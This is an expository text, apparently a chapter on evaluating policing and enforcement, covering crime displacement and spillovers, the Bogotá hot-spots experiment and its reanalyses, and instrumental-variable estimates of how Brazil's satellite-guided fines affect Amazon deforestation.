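Before the trial, an evaluator should decide the smallest benefit worth having and plan for a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude it. Where two maps need the same patrols, even a small advantage may justify cheap software. To estimate the difference to within three percentage points, a trial needs about 8,500 crimes under each condition, roughly four times as many as in the Los Angeles trial. A single police division with 8.3 crimes a day would need almost three years with each map, so several cities would probably have to run the same trial together.

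### Testing the forecast and the response together

These trials sent officers only to the places with the highest forecasts, so they can't show whether patrols would have done more good elsewhere. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial design that addresses this problem, used with a model that helps a mental health center decide whom to contact. The researchers randomly divided people into a group eligible for additional outreach and a group that would get only the existing services. Within the eligible group, they chose people from several levels of predicted risk instead of only those with the highest scores.

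The group without additional outreach shows how accurate the forecasts are at each level of risk, and the difference between the groups shows how much outreach helps at that level. Police could similarly send patrols to randomly chosen cells with low, medium and high forecasts and leave similar cells without them. The force would then learn about both Y(0) and the effect of a patrol, including whether patrols do the most good in the most dangerous cells.

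The two cells described earlier, one with a back alley and one that burglars enter from the street, give an idea of how much data a trial needs. If all medium-risk cells resembled the second, where a patrol lowers the risk from 12% to 6%, the force would need about 350 cell-weeks with patrols and 350 without to detect the effect. If all high-risk cells resembled the first, where a patrol lowers the risk from 30% to 27%, it would need about 3,550 of each. The force could learn fairly quickly that medium-risk patrols work, but it would need years to detect the effect of high-risk patrols. The early result would justify moving some officers to medium-risk cells, provided that the interval for the effect in high-risk cells was already narrow enough to exclude a reduction of six points.

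## Measuring whether crime moved elsewhere

The trials described so far mostly measure crime in the areas police patrol. But a burglar who sees a police car can walk to the next street. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can take several forms.

| What changes | Example | Where it would show in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The burglar breaks into a house two streets away | Burglaries in nearby cells |
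| Time | The burglar comes back after the patrol's shift ends | Burglaries in the same cell at other hours |
| Target | The burglar passes over houses and breaks into shops | The type of building |
| Method | The burglar uses the back door instead of the front | The point of entry |
| Offense | The burglar robs pedestrians instead | Robberies |

Most evaluations look only for movement between places, which is the easiest to measure. (Later sections cover landowners who clear forest elsewhere, drivers who avoid checkpoints and traffickers who change routes.)

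Crime can also fall in places that got no patrols, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Burglars rarely know exactly where a patrol area ends, so they may avoid the surrounding streets too. Displacement and diffusion are both spillovers, meaning effects of enforcement on places that weren't assigned to receive it.

### How displacement inflates a trial's result

Suppose a trial in the invented city has 100 patrolled cells and 100 control cells, and each group would have 30 burglaries a week without patrols. The patrols remove 15 burglaries from the patrolled cells, but the burglars commit 6 of them in the control cells instead.

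| | No patrols | Patrols, no spillover | Six burglaries move to control cells | Control cells also have six fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolled cells | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Control cells | 30 | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| Difference between groups | 0 | 15 | 21 | 9 |
| True reduction in both groups together | 0 | 15 | 9 | 21 |

With displacement, the evaluator compares 36 burglaries in the control cells with 15 in the patrolled cells and reports that the patrols prevented 21, although the total fell by only 9. Each burglary that moves raises the apparent effect by one and lowers the true effect by one, so the comparison overstates the net reduction by twice the number that moved. Diffusion produces the opposite error. If burglary also falls by 6 in the control cells, the evaluator would report a reduction of 9 when the true figure is 21.

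Assigning patrols at random does not prevent this error, because the patrols can move crime into the control cells afterward. In Pittsburgh, the patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer violent crimes than the hot spots where patrols were withheld. If 6 crimes had moved from the first group to the second, the net reduction would be only 12, because each moved crime lowers one count and raises the other.

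### The weighted displacement quotient

An evaluator can look for displacement by counting crimes in three areas: the target area, a buffer around it where crime might move, and a comparison area too far away for the patrols to affect. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, combined these counts into a weighted displacement quotient. In the notation of the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American source of guidance for police, it is

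WDQ = (D<sub>a</sub>/C<sub>a</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>/C<sub>b</sub>) / (R<sub>a</sub>/C<sub>a</sub> − R<sub>b</sub>/C<sub>b</sub>),

where R is the crime count in the target area, D the count in the buffer and C the count in the comparison area, and the subscripts b and a mean before and after the patrols began. Dividing by C removes changes that affected the whole city, such as a cold winter.

If the buffer is the 100 cells that received the displaced burglaries, and a distant comparison area stays at 30 burglaries, the quotient is (36/30 − 30/30) / (15/30 − 30/30) = 0.2/(−0.5) = −0.4. This means that 40% of the burglaries removed from the target area reappeared in the buffer.

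| Quotient | Meaning, if crime fell in the target area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Crime fell by more in the buffer than in the target area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Crime fell in the buffer, but by less |
| 0 | No change in the buffer |
| Between −1 and 0 | Displacement canceled part of the reduction |
| −1 | Displacement canceled all of it |
| Below −1 | Crime rose by more in the buffer than it fell in the target area |

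Bowers and Johnson require the condition in the table's heading because patrols can't have displaced crime unless they reduced it somewhere. The quotient is also unreliable when the reduction is small. If crime falls from 30 to 29 in the target area and rises from 30 to 33 in the buffer, the quotient is −3, which looks like severe displacement but could easily be due to chance.

Displacement into the comparison area causes a worse error. If 3 of the 6 burglaries move to the buffer and the other 3 to the comparison area, both areas rise from 30 to 33, their ratio stays at 1, and the quotient is 0 even though all 6 moved. The quotient also does not detect shifts to other times, targets, methods or offenses unless the evaluator calculates it separately for each.

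The statistic has no confidence interval either, as Wheeler (2018) explains in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*. Wheeler's replacement subtracts the change in a comparison area from the change in the target area, does the same for the buffer with a second comparison area, and adds the two results. In the example, this gives −15 + 6 = −9 burglaries a week. If the counts are Poisson, the standard error is the square root of the sum of all the counts. With one week of data before and one after, and two comparison areas that each stay at 30, the standard error is √231, or about 15, and the 95% interval runs from 39 fewer burglaries to 21 more.

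With longer records, the evaluator would detect the fall in the target area much sooner than the rise in the buffer. The study needs about 4 weeks of records before and 4 after for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 15 burglaries, but about 28 weeks before and 28 after for the same chance of detecting the rise of 6. A two-month study would therefore probably report a significant reduction and no significant displacement, although 40% of the 15 burglaries had moved to the buffer.

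### The evidence that crime mostly stays put

The best-known study designed to look for displacement, published by David Weisburd and colleagues in 2006, took place in Jersey City, New Jersey. Police cracked down on one site known for drug dealing and another known for prostitution, while leaving the surrounding blocks alone. Observers made more than 6,000 observations of 20 minutes each, so the results didn't depend on police records. The researchers found that crime did not simply move to the nearby blocks, which were more likely to improve than to get worse.

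This is good evidence about those two markets, but both depend heavily on location. Dealers need customers who know where to find them, and someone else may already control a new corner. A burglar has no customers to lose by moving, so the result may not apply to burglary.

Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations in 2009 of measures that make crime harder at particular places. They found signs of displacement in about a quarter of the results and of diffusion in another quarter. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the original reduction. Crime doesn't always move, but an even split could also arise if spillovers were usually near zero and their apparent direction were due to chance.

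The most recent large review of hot spots policing, which Anthony Braga and colleagues published in 2019, covers 65 studies, 27 of them randomized trials. Crime fell modestly at the targeted places, and the benefits were more likely to spread to adjacent areas than crime was to move there, according to the Campbell Collaboration's summary, *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime*. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a report by the US National Academies that reaches the same conclusion.

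In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers are too confident in this consensus. Half of the hot spot studies had fewer than 30 treated places per group, and most measured displacement only within a block or two. Among nine studies with more than 15 control places, six found diffusion and three found displacement. If each direction were equally likely, six or more of the nine would find diffusion about 25% of the time.

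Blattman and colleagues also question the precision of the individual results. The 2014 version of the Braga review included 13 estimates of spillovers, and eight had p-values below 0.001. Results that precise are surprising in such small studies. They suspect that many of the studies treated neighboring places as independent when they were not, which would make the standard errors too small. The 2019 review includes more studies, but pooling more results with the same problem would not correct it.

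The effects reported in reviews are also hard to convert into numbers of crimes. Braga and Weisburd note that the 2019 review measures effects in standard deviations. The average spillover in the 2014 review was a reduction of 0.104 standard deviations. In the experiment that Blattman and colleagues ran in Bogotá, Colombia, about 52,000 streets were near a street with extra patrols. If crime had fallen by 0.104 standard deviations on each of those nearby streets, the city would have had about 5,000 fewer crimes. That is 13% of its total and many times the number of crimes on the patrolled streets. An average from small areas around a few dozen hot spots can't be extended to a whole city in this way.

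### How the Bogotá experiment worked

Bogotá has 136,984 street segments, each running from one intersection to the next. In 2016 the city selected 1,919 of them for the experiment, using past crime records and police officers' local knowledge. The researchers randomly chose 756 to receive extra patrols for eight months. Officers visited these streets at least six more times a day, for at least 15 minutes each time. Average patrol time rose from 92 minutes a day to 169. A second lottery gave 201 streets better lighting and trash collection, and 75 streets received both treatments.

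Because the city hired no new officers, the extra patrols took time from other streets. At most two of the roughly 130 streets in each patrol area received extra patrols, so each of the others lost about a minute of patrol time a day. Police devices recorded the patrols' positions every 30 seconds, which let the researchers check that officers had followed the plan.

Blattman and colleagues did not know how far crime might move, so they sorted the untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated street: less than 250 meters, 250 to 500 meters, and more than 500 meters. They had decided in advance to combine the two outer bands if crime did not differ significantly between them. It didn't, so all untreated streets more than 250 meters away became the control group. They could then estimate the direct effect by comparing treated streets with the control group, and the spillover by comparing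 nearby untreated streets with the control group. Another 77,848 streets lay within 250 meters of one of the 1,919 streets in the experimental sample, so the study could detect much smaller spillovers than earlier studies could.

Nearby and distant streets differ for reasons unrelated to the patrols. A street in the crowded center has many candidate streets around it, so it ends up near a treated street in almost every possible draw, while a street in a quiet suburb rarely does. Simply comparing the bands would therefore partly compare the center with the suburbs, and the center has more crime. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each street by the inverse of its probability of being in its band, and by adjusting for past crime.

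The streets in the center also tend to fall in the same band, so thousands of streets provide only as much information as a few dozen clusters. These clusters have no fixed boundaries, which rules out the standard corrections. Blattman and colleagues used randomization inference instead. They simulated the lottery thousands of times, assuming the treatments had no effect on any street, and recalculated the estimate for each draw. The p-value is the share of draws that give an estimate at least as extreme as the real one. When they left out the weights and used conventional standard errors, displacement appeared much larger and highly significant.

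The researchers also surveyed about 24,000 people, because extra patrols might have changed how often victims report crime. Only 27% of victims said they had reported the crime. People on streets with extra patrols were no more likely than others to say they would report a future one. This suggests that the patrols did not increase reporting, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior. The survey covered only 480 streets outside the experimental sample, so the estimates for nearby streets depend on police records.

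### What the Bogotá estimates can rule out

The main estimates in the 2019 working paper cover eight months of reported crime.

| Treatment and streets | Change in crimes per street | Number of streets | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patrols, treated streets | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| City services, treated streets | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Extra patrols, streets within 250 meters | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
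| City services, streets within 250 meters | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

The two treatments prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets, while crime across the city rose by about 800, or 2%. None of these estimates is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the net change runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more.

Displacement alone is unlikely to explain the central estimate of 872 additional crimes on nearby streets. Judging by the average counts in a later reanalysis, the 756 patrolled streets had about 700 crimes during the experiment, and the estimates imply that they would have had about 780 without the extra patrols. Even if all 780 had moved to nearby streets, they would not account for the full increase. The patrols could have led offenders to commit more crimes than before, perhaps because the new places were less profitable, but chance is a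 simpler explanation. The result also depends on how the researchers model spillovers. When they used the number of treated streets within 250 meters instead of only whether there was one, the estimated spillover from patrols became slightly negative and was far from statistically significant.

Blattman and colleagues emphasize that they can rule out a citywide fall in crime of more than 2% to 3%. But the patrolled streets had only about 2% of the city's crime, so eliminating all of it without any displacement would have reduced citywide crime by only about 2%. The experiment therefore rules out a large diffusion of benefits, but it can't distinguish between 100 crimes prevented and 100 crimes moved elsewhere, since both results are well inside the interval.

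Poor location data contributed to this problem. The 1,919 streets accounted for 21% of recorded crime in the data available when the city chose them, but only about 6% during the experiment. Police corrected many crime locations in the meantime, and the old and new counts for individual streets had a correlation of only 0.35. With a more accurate selection, the city could have patrolled streets with more crime to prevent, which would have made both the direct effect and any displacement easier to detect.

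The estimates also changed between versions of the paper, so the figures of 100 and 800, which come from the 2019 version, are rough. The 2017 working paper by Blattman and colleagues, as revised in 2018, estimated a net rise of about 1,000 crimes, and its main estimate of crimes prevented on treated streets was less than one. The journal article, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), still finds modest direct effects and displacement nearby, and rules out a citywide fall of more than 2%. *Micro Places*, a summary by the policing research center CEBCP, puts the article's estimated fall on streets with both treatments at 45.6%, compared with 57% in the 2019 version. CEBCP also says that displacement more than canceled the crime deterred, which is too strong a claim for estimates this uncertain.

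### Property crime or violent crime?

In the 2019 version, property crime rose by 990 across the city and violent crime fell by 177, including 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. None of these changes is statistically significant by itself. The difference between the changes in property and violent crime has a p-value of 0.071. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who still wants money will go elsewhere, while a fight that police interrupt may never resume. The city attributed 81% of its 2015 homicides to fights.

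Zhong (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* and concluded the opposite, that violent crime moved and property crime did not. The p-values for displacement caused by the patrols are below.

| Type of crime | Blattman and colleagues, within 250 meters | Zhong, within 125 meters: any crime on the street | Zhong, within 125 meters: number of crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
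| Violent | 0.606 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Property | 0.085 | 0.390 | 0.325 |

The disagreement starts with the tests' assumptions. To repeat the lottery on a computer, analysts need to know how many crimes each street would have had under every draw. Blattman and colleagues fill in the observed count each time, which is correct only under the sharp null hypothesis that patrols affect no street, including the patrolled ones. But an evaluator looking for displacement wants to test a narrower hypothesis, that patrols have no effect on other streets, whatever their effect on the patrolled ones.

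Suppose patrols reduced crime on one street from two crimes to one. The original test still counts one crime there in simulated draws where the street is unpatrolled but near a patrolled one. Low counts like this make the simulated neighbors look safer than they should, so the real neighbors can look unusually dangerous. In Zhong's simulations, a test of this kind found spillovers about 10% of the time when there were none, twice the intended rate.

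Zhong avoids the problem by using only streets that had no patrols in either the real draw or the simulated one. For each simulated draw, the test calculates the difference between nearby and distant streets in this set twice, once using the real patrol locations and once using the simulated ones. The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated difference is at least as large as the real one.

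The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to this correction. Zhong uses a 125-meter band, so crime that moves one block would be easier to detect, but crime that moves 200 meters would count toward the comparison group. Zhong's main analysis compares simple averages, without the weights and adjustments for past crime that Blattman and colleagues used. Any of these choices could change which type of crime appears to move.

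Zhong's test is better suited to the question, but its result for violent crime is still weak. To guarantee an error rate of 5%, the test requires a p-value of 0.025 or less, and both 0.027 and 0.047 are too high, although Zhong's simulations suggest that this threshold is stricter than necessary. After a correction for testing several distances, the result is significant only at the 10% level. The pattern across distances is also odd. The test finds signs of displacement within 125 meters and beyond 250 meters, but not when it starts at 125 meters. Zhong suggests that more dangerous offenders move farther away, but the evidence for this disappears after the same correction. The test also doesn't estimate how many violent crimes moved.

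Neither study establishes which crimes moved in Bogotá. An evaluator should not assume that patrols push only minor offenses onto neighboring streets, especially if the case for the patrols depends on preventing murders.

### Why crime might move in one city and not another

An earlier trial in Medellín, Colombia, found no displacement. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, report fewer car thefts at patrolled hot spots and at nearby ones, and estimate that car thefts fell by 11% across the city. The patrols had no direct effect on other crimes.

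Santiago Tobón, who worked on both experiments, offers an explanation in *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime*. Crimes without a lasting motive, such as killings in a fight, should not move when police prevent them. Crimes for profit should move if offenders can earn as much elsewhere, as with property crime in Bogotá. If the profits are concentrated in a few places, as Tobón believes they were for car theft in Medellín, offenders have nowhere equally profitable to go.

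This explanation is plausible and also fits the drug and prostitution markets in Jersey City. But Tobón proposed it after seeing the results, and car theft was the only crime that fell at Medellín's patrolled hot spots, so chance may have played a part. A future trial could test the explanation by classifying crimes in advance by whether offenders could easily commit them elsewhere.

### Designing a trial that can find displaced crime

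A buffer between patrolled and control cells keeps displaced burglaries out of the control group, and counting crimes in the buffer separately shows how many moved there. If the buffer is too wide, the displaced burglaries take longer to detect. Suppose 6 burglaries a week move into 50 ordinary cells that normally have 2.5 a week in total. An evaluator comparing those cells with 50 similar ones far away would detect the rise in about three weeks. If the evaluator instead counted crimes in 400 cells around the patrols, detecting the same 6 burglaries would take about ten weeks. A buffer that is too narrow misses some of the displaced burglaries, so it makes sense to plan for several bands, as the Bogotá researchers did.

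The evaluator can also vary the share of flagged cells that get patrols in different districts. Suppose each district has 20 flagged cells, which together have 6 burglaries a week without patrols. A lottery first decides whether each district will patrol none, half or all of these cells. In the districts that patrol half, a second lottery picks the cells. If patrols halve burglary and 40% of the removed burglaries move to the unpatrolled cells, those districts have 1.5 burglaries a week in patrolled cells and 3.6 in the others. The difference between these figures suggests that the patrols prevented 2.1 burglaries. But the total is 5.1, compared with 6 in districts without patrols, so the net reduction is 0.9. The districts that patrol every flagged cell show whether burglars move to streets outside the flagged cells.

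Like any trial that randomizes districts, this design may need more districts than a city has. It also leaves fewer cells for estimating the direct effect. Blattman and colleagues suggest a related approach, patrolling clusters of adjacent streets so that offenders have farther to go.

Evaluators should also add up crimes over the whole city. In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Tobón gives the example of a hot spot where patrols eliminate all 10 crimes and the offenders spread them over 20 neighboring streets. The rise of half a crime per street may not be statistically significant, so an evaluator could detect the fall of 10 and miss that the total hasn't changed. The total should include the places that lost patrol time. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues estimate that an extra hour of patrols a day prevented about 0.1 crimes on a street over eight months. If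 patrol time is equally effective everywhere, taking a minute from each of many streets and giving the time to two others prevents no crime overall, because the added crimes on the many streets equal the crimes prevented on the two.

Even citywide counts don't include crimes that offenders commit after leaving the city, and events that affect the whole city can hide a small change. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to randomize among cities, which would be expensive and require many cities to cooperate.

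The hardest requirement to meet is statistical power. In Bogotá, detecting a rise of 0.017 crimes per street with 80% power would take about 50,000 nearby streets and as many distant ones, if the streets were independent. But if all 74 crimes that the patrols prevented had moved to the 52,095 nearby streets, the rise would have been only 0.0014 per street. Detecting that would take about 7 million streets in each group. Patrolling places with much more crime would make displacement easier to detect, because more crimes could move.

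Researchers who find no significant spillover should still include the estimated spillover in the net effect and report the interval for that effect. Blattman and colleagues had planned to ignore spillovers if the difference between nearby and distant streets was not significant at the 10% level. Their result was close to that threshold, and they later called the rule too permissive because a spillover large enough to cancel the direct effect can still be too uncertain to pass the test.

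## Estimating the effect of enforcement without a trial: deforestation in the Amazon

Governments usually don't choose at random which places get more enforcement. An agency uses a new source of information to decide where to send its officers, and years may pass before anyone evaluates the results. An evaluator then has to find places that got less enforcement for a reason unrelated to the harm that would otherwise occur there. Clouds provide such a reason in the Brazilian Amazon because they hide the forest from the satellites that guide inspectors, so a municipality tends to get less enforcement in a cloudy year.

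### From satellite image to fine

Since 2004, Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has run a monitoring system called DETER. It compares satellite images of the same place from two dates and issues an alert with the coordinates where forest has disappeared. The alerts go to Ibama, the federal environmental police, whose officers visit the sites and punish those responsible. At first, INPE produced alert maps every two weeks, but from 2011 it processed new images every weekday.

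*DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), the working paper behind most of this section, explains why officers need to reach a clearing quickly. Before DETER, Ibama relied on its own intelligence and a telephone hotline, and officers often arrived after the clearing had ended. Officers can seize or destroy a tractor they find at the site, but owners rarely leave expensive machines behind once the trees are down. Officers can also fine offenders and impose embargoes that block their access to farm credit. Nearly all clearing in the region is illegal, so an officer who reaches a fresh clearing usually has someone to punish.

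INPE measures the outcome with a separate survey, PRODES, which has mapped clearing in the Amazon every year since 1988. Its images show details of 20 to 30 meters, compared with 250 meters for DETER in the years studied, and most are taken in the dry season, when there are fewer clouds. Ibama's officers do not contribute to these maps, so extra visits can't inflate the recorded clearing the way extra patrols inflate drug arrests.

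The survey still has gaps. It counts only the near-complete removal of original forest, so it misses the clearing of forest that has grown back. INPE also publishes only clearings of more than 6.25 hectares. *Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (2025) points out that a small addition can therefore take a patch over the limit and make several years of clearing appear at once. Landowners who keep their clearings small may never appear in the data.

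Evaluators of forecasts can borrow the Amazon studies' method for measuring deterrence, which relies on accidents that keep information from reaching officers. If a police force's forecasting software crashed on some days for reasons unrelated to crime, an evaluator could use the crashes as the Amazon studies used clouds. The studies can't show how to score a forecast, because DETER detects recent clearing rather than forecasting it.

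### Why fines appear to do nothing

Suppose ranchers would clear 20 square kilometers in one municipality and 10 in another if nobody stopped them. Ibama issues 10 fines in the first and none in the second, and each fine prevents one square kilometer of clearing. Both municipalities then lose 10 square kilometers of forest. An analyst who compares them concludes that fines do nothing, although they prevented half the clearing in the first municipality. The comparison is misleading because Ibama enforces more where there is more clearing, a problem economists call reverse causality.

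Real data show the same pattern. Assunção and colleagues studied 521 Amazon municipalities from 2006 to 2016. Their simple regression of each year's clearing on the number of fines in the previous year gave an estimated effect of almost exactly zero. Taken at face value, the 95% interval rules out that halving the number of fines would raise clearing by more than about 0.5%. More data would narrow the interval but not remove the bias.

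This regression compares each municipality with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as soil quality. Reverse causality remains, because the pressure to clear land also changes over time. If a new road brings ranchers into a municipality for several years, both clearing and fines will rise.

### How clouds take the place of a lottery

An instrument is a source of variation in enforcement that affects the outcome only through enforcement. A lottery that decides where officers go would be ideal. Assunção and colleagues use as their instrument the share of each municipality that clouds hid from DETER, averaged over the months of the year. DETER issues no alerts for ground beneath clouds, so officers are less likely to go there. If clouds are not otherwise connected with clearing, any extra clearing after a cloudy year must be due to weaker enforcement.

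The first equation predicts enforcement from clouds:

Fines<sub>i,t</sub> = β Clouds<sub>i,t</sub> + γX<sub>i,t</sub> + α<sub>i</sub> + φ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>i,t</sub>.

The number of fines in municipality i in year t depends on its cloud cover, which runs from 0 for a clear year to 1 for a completely clouded one. It also depends on a set of control variables X, a constant for the municipality (α<sub>i</sub>), a constant for the year (φ<sub>t</sub>) and an unexplained remainder. The second equation relates clearing to the previous year's fines:

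Clearing<sub>i,t</sub> = δ Fines<sub>i,t−1</sub> + θX<sub>i,t</sub> + ψ<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub> + ξ<sub>i,t</sub>.

Here δ is the effect of one more fine, and the other terms play the same roles as before. The one-year delay gives landowners time to notice that enforcement has changed. Two-stage least squares replaces the actual number of fines in the second equation with the number that the first equation predicts. As a result, the estimate no longer reflects differences in fines that arose because ranchers were clearing more land.

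The controls are rainfall, temperature, the area that PRODES could not photograph, and the prices of six farm products, weighted by how much of each the municipality produces. The constants for each year remove the effect of anything that affects the whole Amazon at once, such as a new national law. The estimate therefore compares years when a municipality was unusually cloudy, relative to the rest of the region, with years when it was unusually clear.

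Assunção and colleagues measure clearing with the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), where y is the cleared area in square kilometers. It behaves like a logarithm for large areas but is also defined when y is zero. With a single instrument, the estimate of δ is the instrument's effect on clearing divided by its effect on fines. Going from a clear year to a completely clouded one reduces the number of fines by 9.66 and raises the next year's clearing by 0.486 on this scale. Dividing 0.486 by −9.66 gives −0.0503, so each fine reduces the next year's clearing by about 5%.

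Few municipalities go from completely clear to completely clouded. A more typical change is one standard deviation, or 0.23. That much extra cloud leads to about 2.2 fewer fines, which is 23% of the average of 9.87 (Assunção and colleagues say "nearly 25%"). It also leads to about 12% more deforestation the next year.

### Why the headline changed from 44% to 25%

The 2019 paper's best-known estimate is that halving enforcement raises clearing by 44%. The published version, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), instead reports that increasing enforcement by half reduces clearing by 25%. The estimated effect per fine is the same in both versions.

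| | 2019 working paper | 2023 article |
|---|---|---|
| Effect per fine, inverse hyperbolic sine (standard error) | −0.0503 (0.0177) | −0.0503 (0.0235) |
| Effect per fine, logarithm (standard error) | −0.0743 (0.0290) | −0.0743 (0.0399) |
| First-stage F-statistic | 14.7 | 10.1 |
| Headline | Half the enforcement, 44% more clearing | Half as much enforcement again, 25% less clearing |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of scale. The 44% figure uses the logarithm of the cleared area plus 0.01 square kilometers, because zero has no logarithm. On that scale, a change from no clearing to 1 square kilometer counts as much as a change from 1 to 100. On the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, the first change counts a fifth as much as the second. The 44% figure therefore depends more on municipalities where there was almost no clearing to prevent. On the inverse hyperbolic sine scale, halving enforcement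 raises clearing by about 28%.

The 2023 article has larger standard errors because it accounts for nearby municipalities often having similar cloud cover in the same year. With these errors, the estimate behind the 44% figure is no longer significant at the 5% level, and its 95% interval runs from 2% less clearing to 112% more. The interval for the 28% figure runs from 2% to 61% more clearing.

Even these intervals may be unreliable, because clouds account for little of the variation in fines. Analysts usually check this with the first-stage F-statistic, which, with one instrument, is the squared ratio of the cloud coefficient to its standard error. By convention it should exceed 10, and in the 2023 article it barely does. An interval calculated from the published coefficients to fully allow for first-stage uncertainty runs from about 7% to 105% more clearing when enforcement halves. The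 studies therefore give fairly good evidence that weaker enforcement leads to more clearing, but a government considering a budget cut could not use them to predict how much more.

### Could clouds affect clearing in other ways?

Clouds bring rain, and ranchers may find it harder to fell and burn trees in a wet year. If the controls for weather miss part of this effect, the estimated effect of enforcement will include that part. Weather stations are scarce in the Amazon, so the rainfall and temperature data are imperfect. Assunção and colleagues repeated the analysis with other weather datasets, and the effect per fine stayed between −0.048 and −0.052. This makes it less likely that errors in the rainfall and temperature data explain the result, but it doesn't rule out bias from other conditions that accompany clouds.

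A stronger test in the 2023 article uses the years before DETER, when there were no alerts for clouds to block. If clouds affected clearing directly, cloudy years should have led to more clearing even then. Using NASA's cloud data, Assunção and colleagues found no such increase from 2002 to 2004. From 2006 on, more clearing consistently followed cloudy years. The test is limited because it includes only three years without DETER, and in one of them, 2002, the link was statistically significant in the opposite direction. But it is the best evidence that clouds matter because they block alerts.

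Assunção and colleagues also checked the timing. Next year's clouds can't affect this year's enforcement, so a link between them would suggest that something else was driving both. They found no significant link between future clouds and either fines or clearing. In monthly data, the only significant fall in fines came two months after cloudy weather, which is plausible if officers need several weeks to visit a site and complete the paperwork.

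Clouds could also create a false effect through PRODES. If they hid a clearing from last year's survey, PRODES would count it this year, so deforestation would appear to rise after a cloudy year even if enforcement had no effect. The main regressions control for areas PRODES could not photograph in the current year, but not in the year before. The test on the years before DETER offers some protection, because the same error would have appeared then too. An evaluator could check more directly by using the public data to add the previous year's visibility to the regressions.

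A result that appears only in the 2019 paper gives more reason for doubt. Assunção and colleagues used cloud cover in the same way to estimate the effect of fines on farming, and found that each additional fine raised the value of crops the next year by 4% to 5%. They suggest that enforcement may have made property rights more secure or pushed farmers to use their land better. But an effect that large would mean that halving the number of fines cuts the value of crops by nearly a fifth. A simpler explanation is that cloudy years are bad for crops, perhaps because there is less sunlight, which the analysis does not control for. If so, clouds affect farm incomes independently of Ibama's enforcement, and farm incomes may affect clearing. Poorer farmers might clear less land because they can't afford the work, or more to make up for lost income, so the direction of the error is unclear.

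### What a fine stands for

No dataset shows where Ibama's officers went, so Assunção and colleagues use fines as a proxy for their presence. Offenders rarely pay these fines, and the main deterrent may be having a tractor seized. Clouds probably reduce fines, seizures and embargoes together, and the method attributes their combined effect to fines. The results therefore don't show that Ibama could reduce clearing by 5% just by writing one more fine in each municipality.

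Counts of fines also miss some enforcement. If officers destroy a bulldozer but can't identify its owner, they may have nobody to fine. Suppose that clouds prevent two visits for every fine they prevent. The estimated effect per fine would then be the effect of two visits, and an agency that used it to plan individual visits would expect twice the actual benefit from each one.

The estimate covers only enforcement that clouds can change. Officers sometimes visit a site because of a tip or an earlier investigation, whether or not the satellite can see it. These visits may be more or less effective than those that follow an alert, and this method can't measure their effect. The method is also less reliable for changes in enforcement larger than clouds typically cause. Halving the average number of fines is about twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cloud cover, which is within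 the range of the data. Estimates of the total forest area saved depend on what would happen if enforcement ended altogether, which is a much larger change.

Another complication is that cloudy years tend to follow each other. *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments* (Picchetti, 2026) shows that the cloud method then mixes the effects of fines from different years. Suppose that one more fine reduces clearing by 1% in the same year, 4% in the next and 2% in the year after that, and that cloud cover in successive years has a correlation of 0.3. The estimate for the next year would be about 4% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% = 4.9%, because a municipality that was cloudy last year is more likely to have been cloudy the year before and to be cloudy now. Some of the 5% may therefore come from fines in other years, but the finding that enforcement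 reduces clearing still holds.

Picchetti proposes treating only the unpredictable part of each year's clouds as random, and testing every plausible value of the correlation between one year's clouds and the next's, since ten or so years are too few to estimate it well. Using only the unpredictable part removes the effects of earlier fines from the estimate, but not those of later fines, because an unusually cloudy year also makes the next year likely to be cloudy.

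### Did the clearing move next door?

A rancher who fears inspectors in one municipality could clear land in another. To test for this, Assunção and colleagues changed the outcome from clearing in the municipality where fines were issued to total clearing in its neighbors. They kept the same instrument and added controls for the neighbors' weather, farm prices and cloud cover. If enforcement had displaced clearing to nearby municipalities, the estimated effect of fines on the neighbors' clearing would be positive.

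| Where clearing was measured | Effect of one fine (standard error) |
|---|---|
| The municipality itself | −0.050 (0.018) |
| Municipalities that share a border with it | −0.069 (0.024) |
| The three nearest municipalities | −0.078 (0.025) |
| Municipalities within 100 km, with nearer ones counting more | −0.092 (0.028) |

Clearing also fell in neighboring municipalities, under every definition of "neighboring". Assunção and colleagues interpret this as a diffusion of benefits, in which news of enforcement discourages landowners across the region from clearing. They argue that displacement is unlikely because DETER monitors the whole Amazon, so ranchers can't avoid detection by moving. Clearing under cloud cover wouldn't help much either, since ranchers keep using the land and the satellite can see it once the clouds pass.

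The argument is reasonable, but, oddly, a fine appears to reduce clearing by a larger percentage in neighboring municipalities than in the one where Ibama issued it. The standard errors are large enough for this to be chance. Clouds could also be linked to something else that affects clearing across a whole region, which would bias the main estimate too. The 2019 abstract says that displacement does not explain the results, but the 2023 abstract omits this statement, and the article's main text does not report the test.

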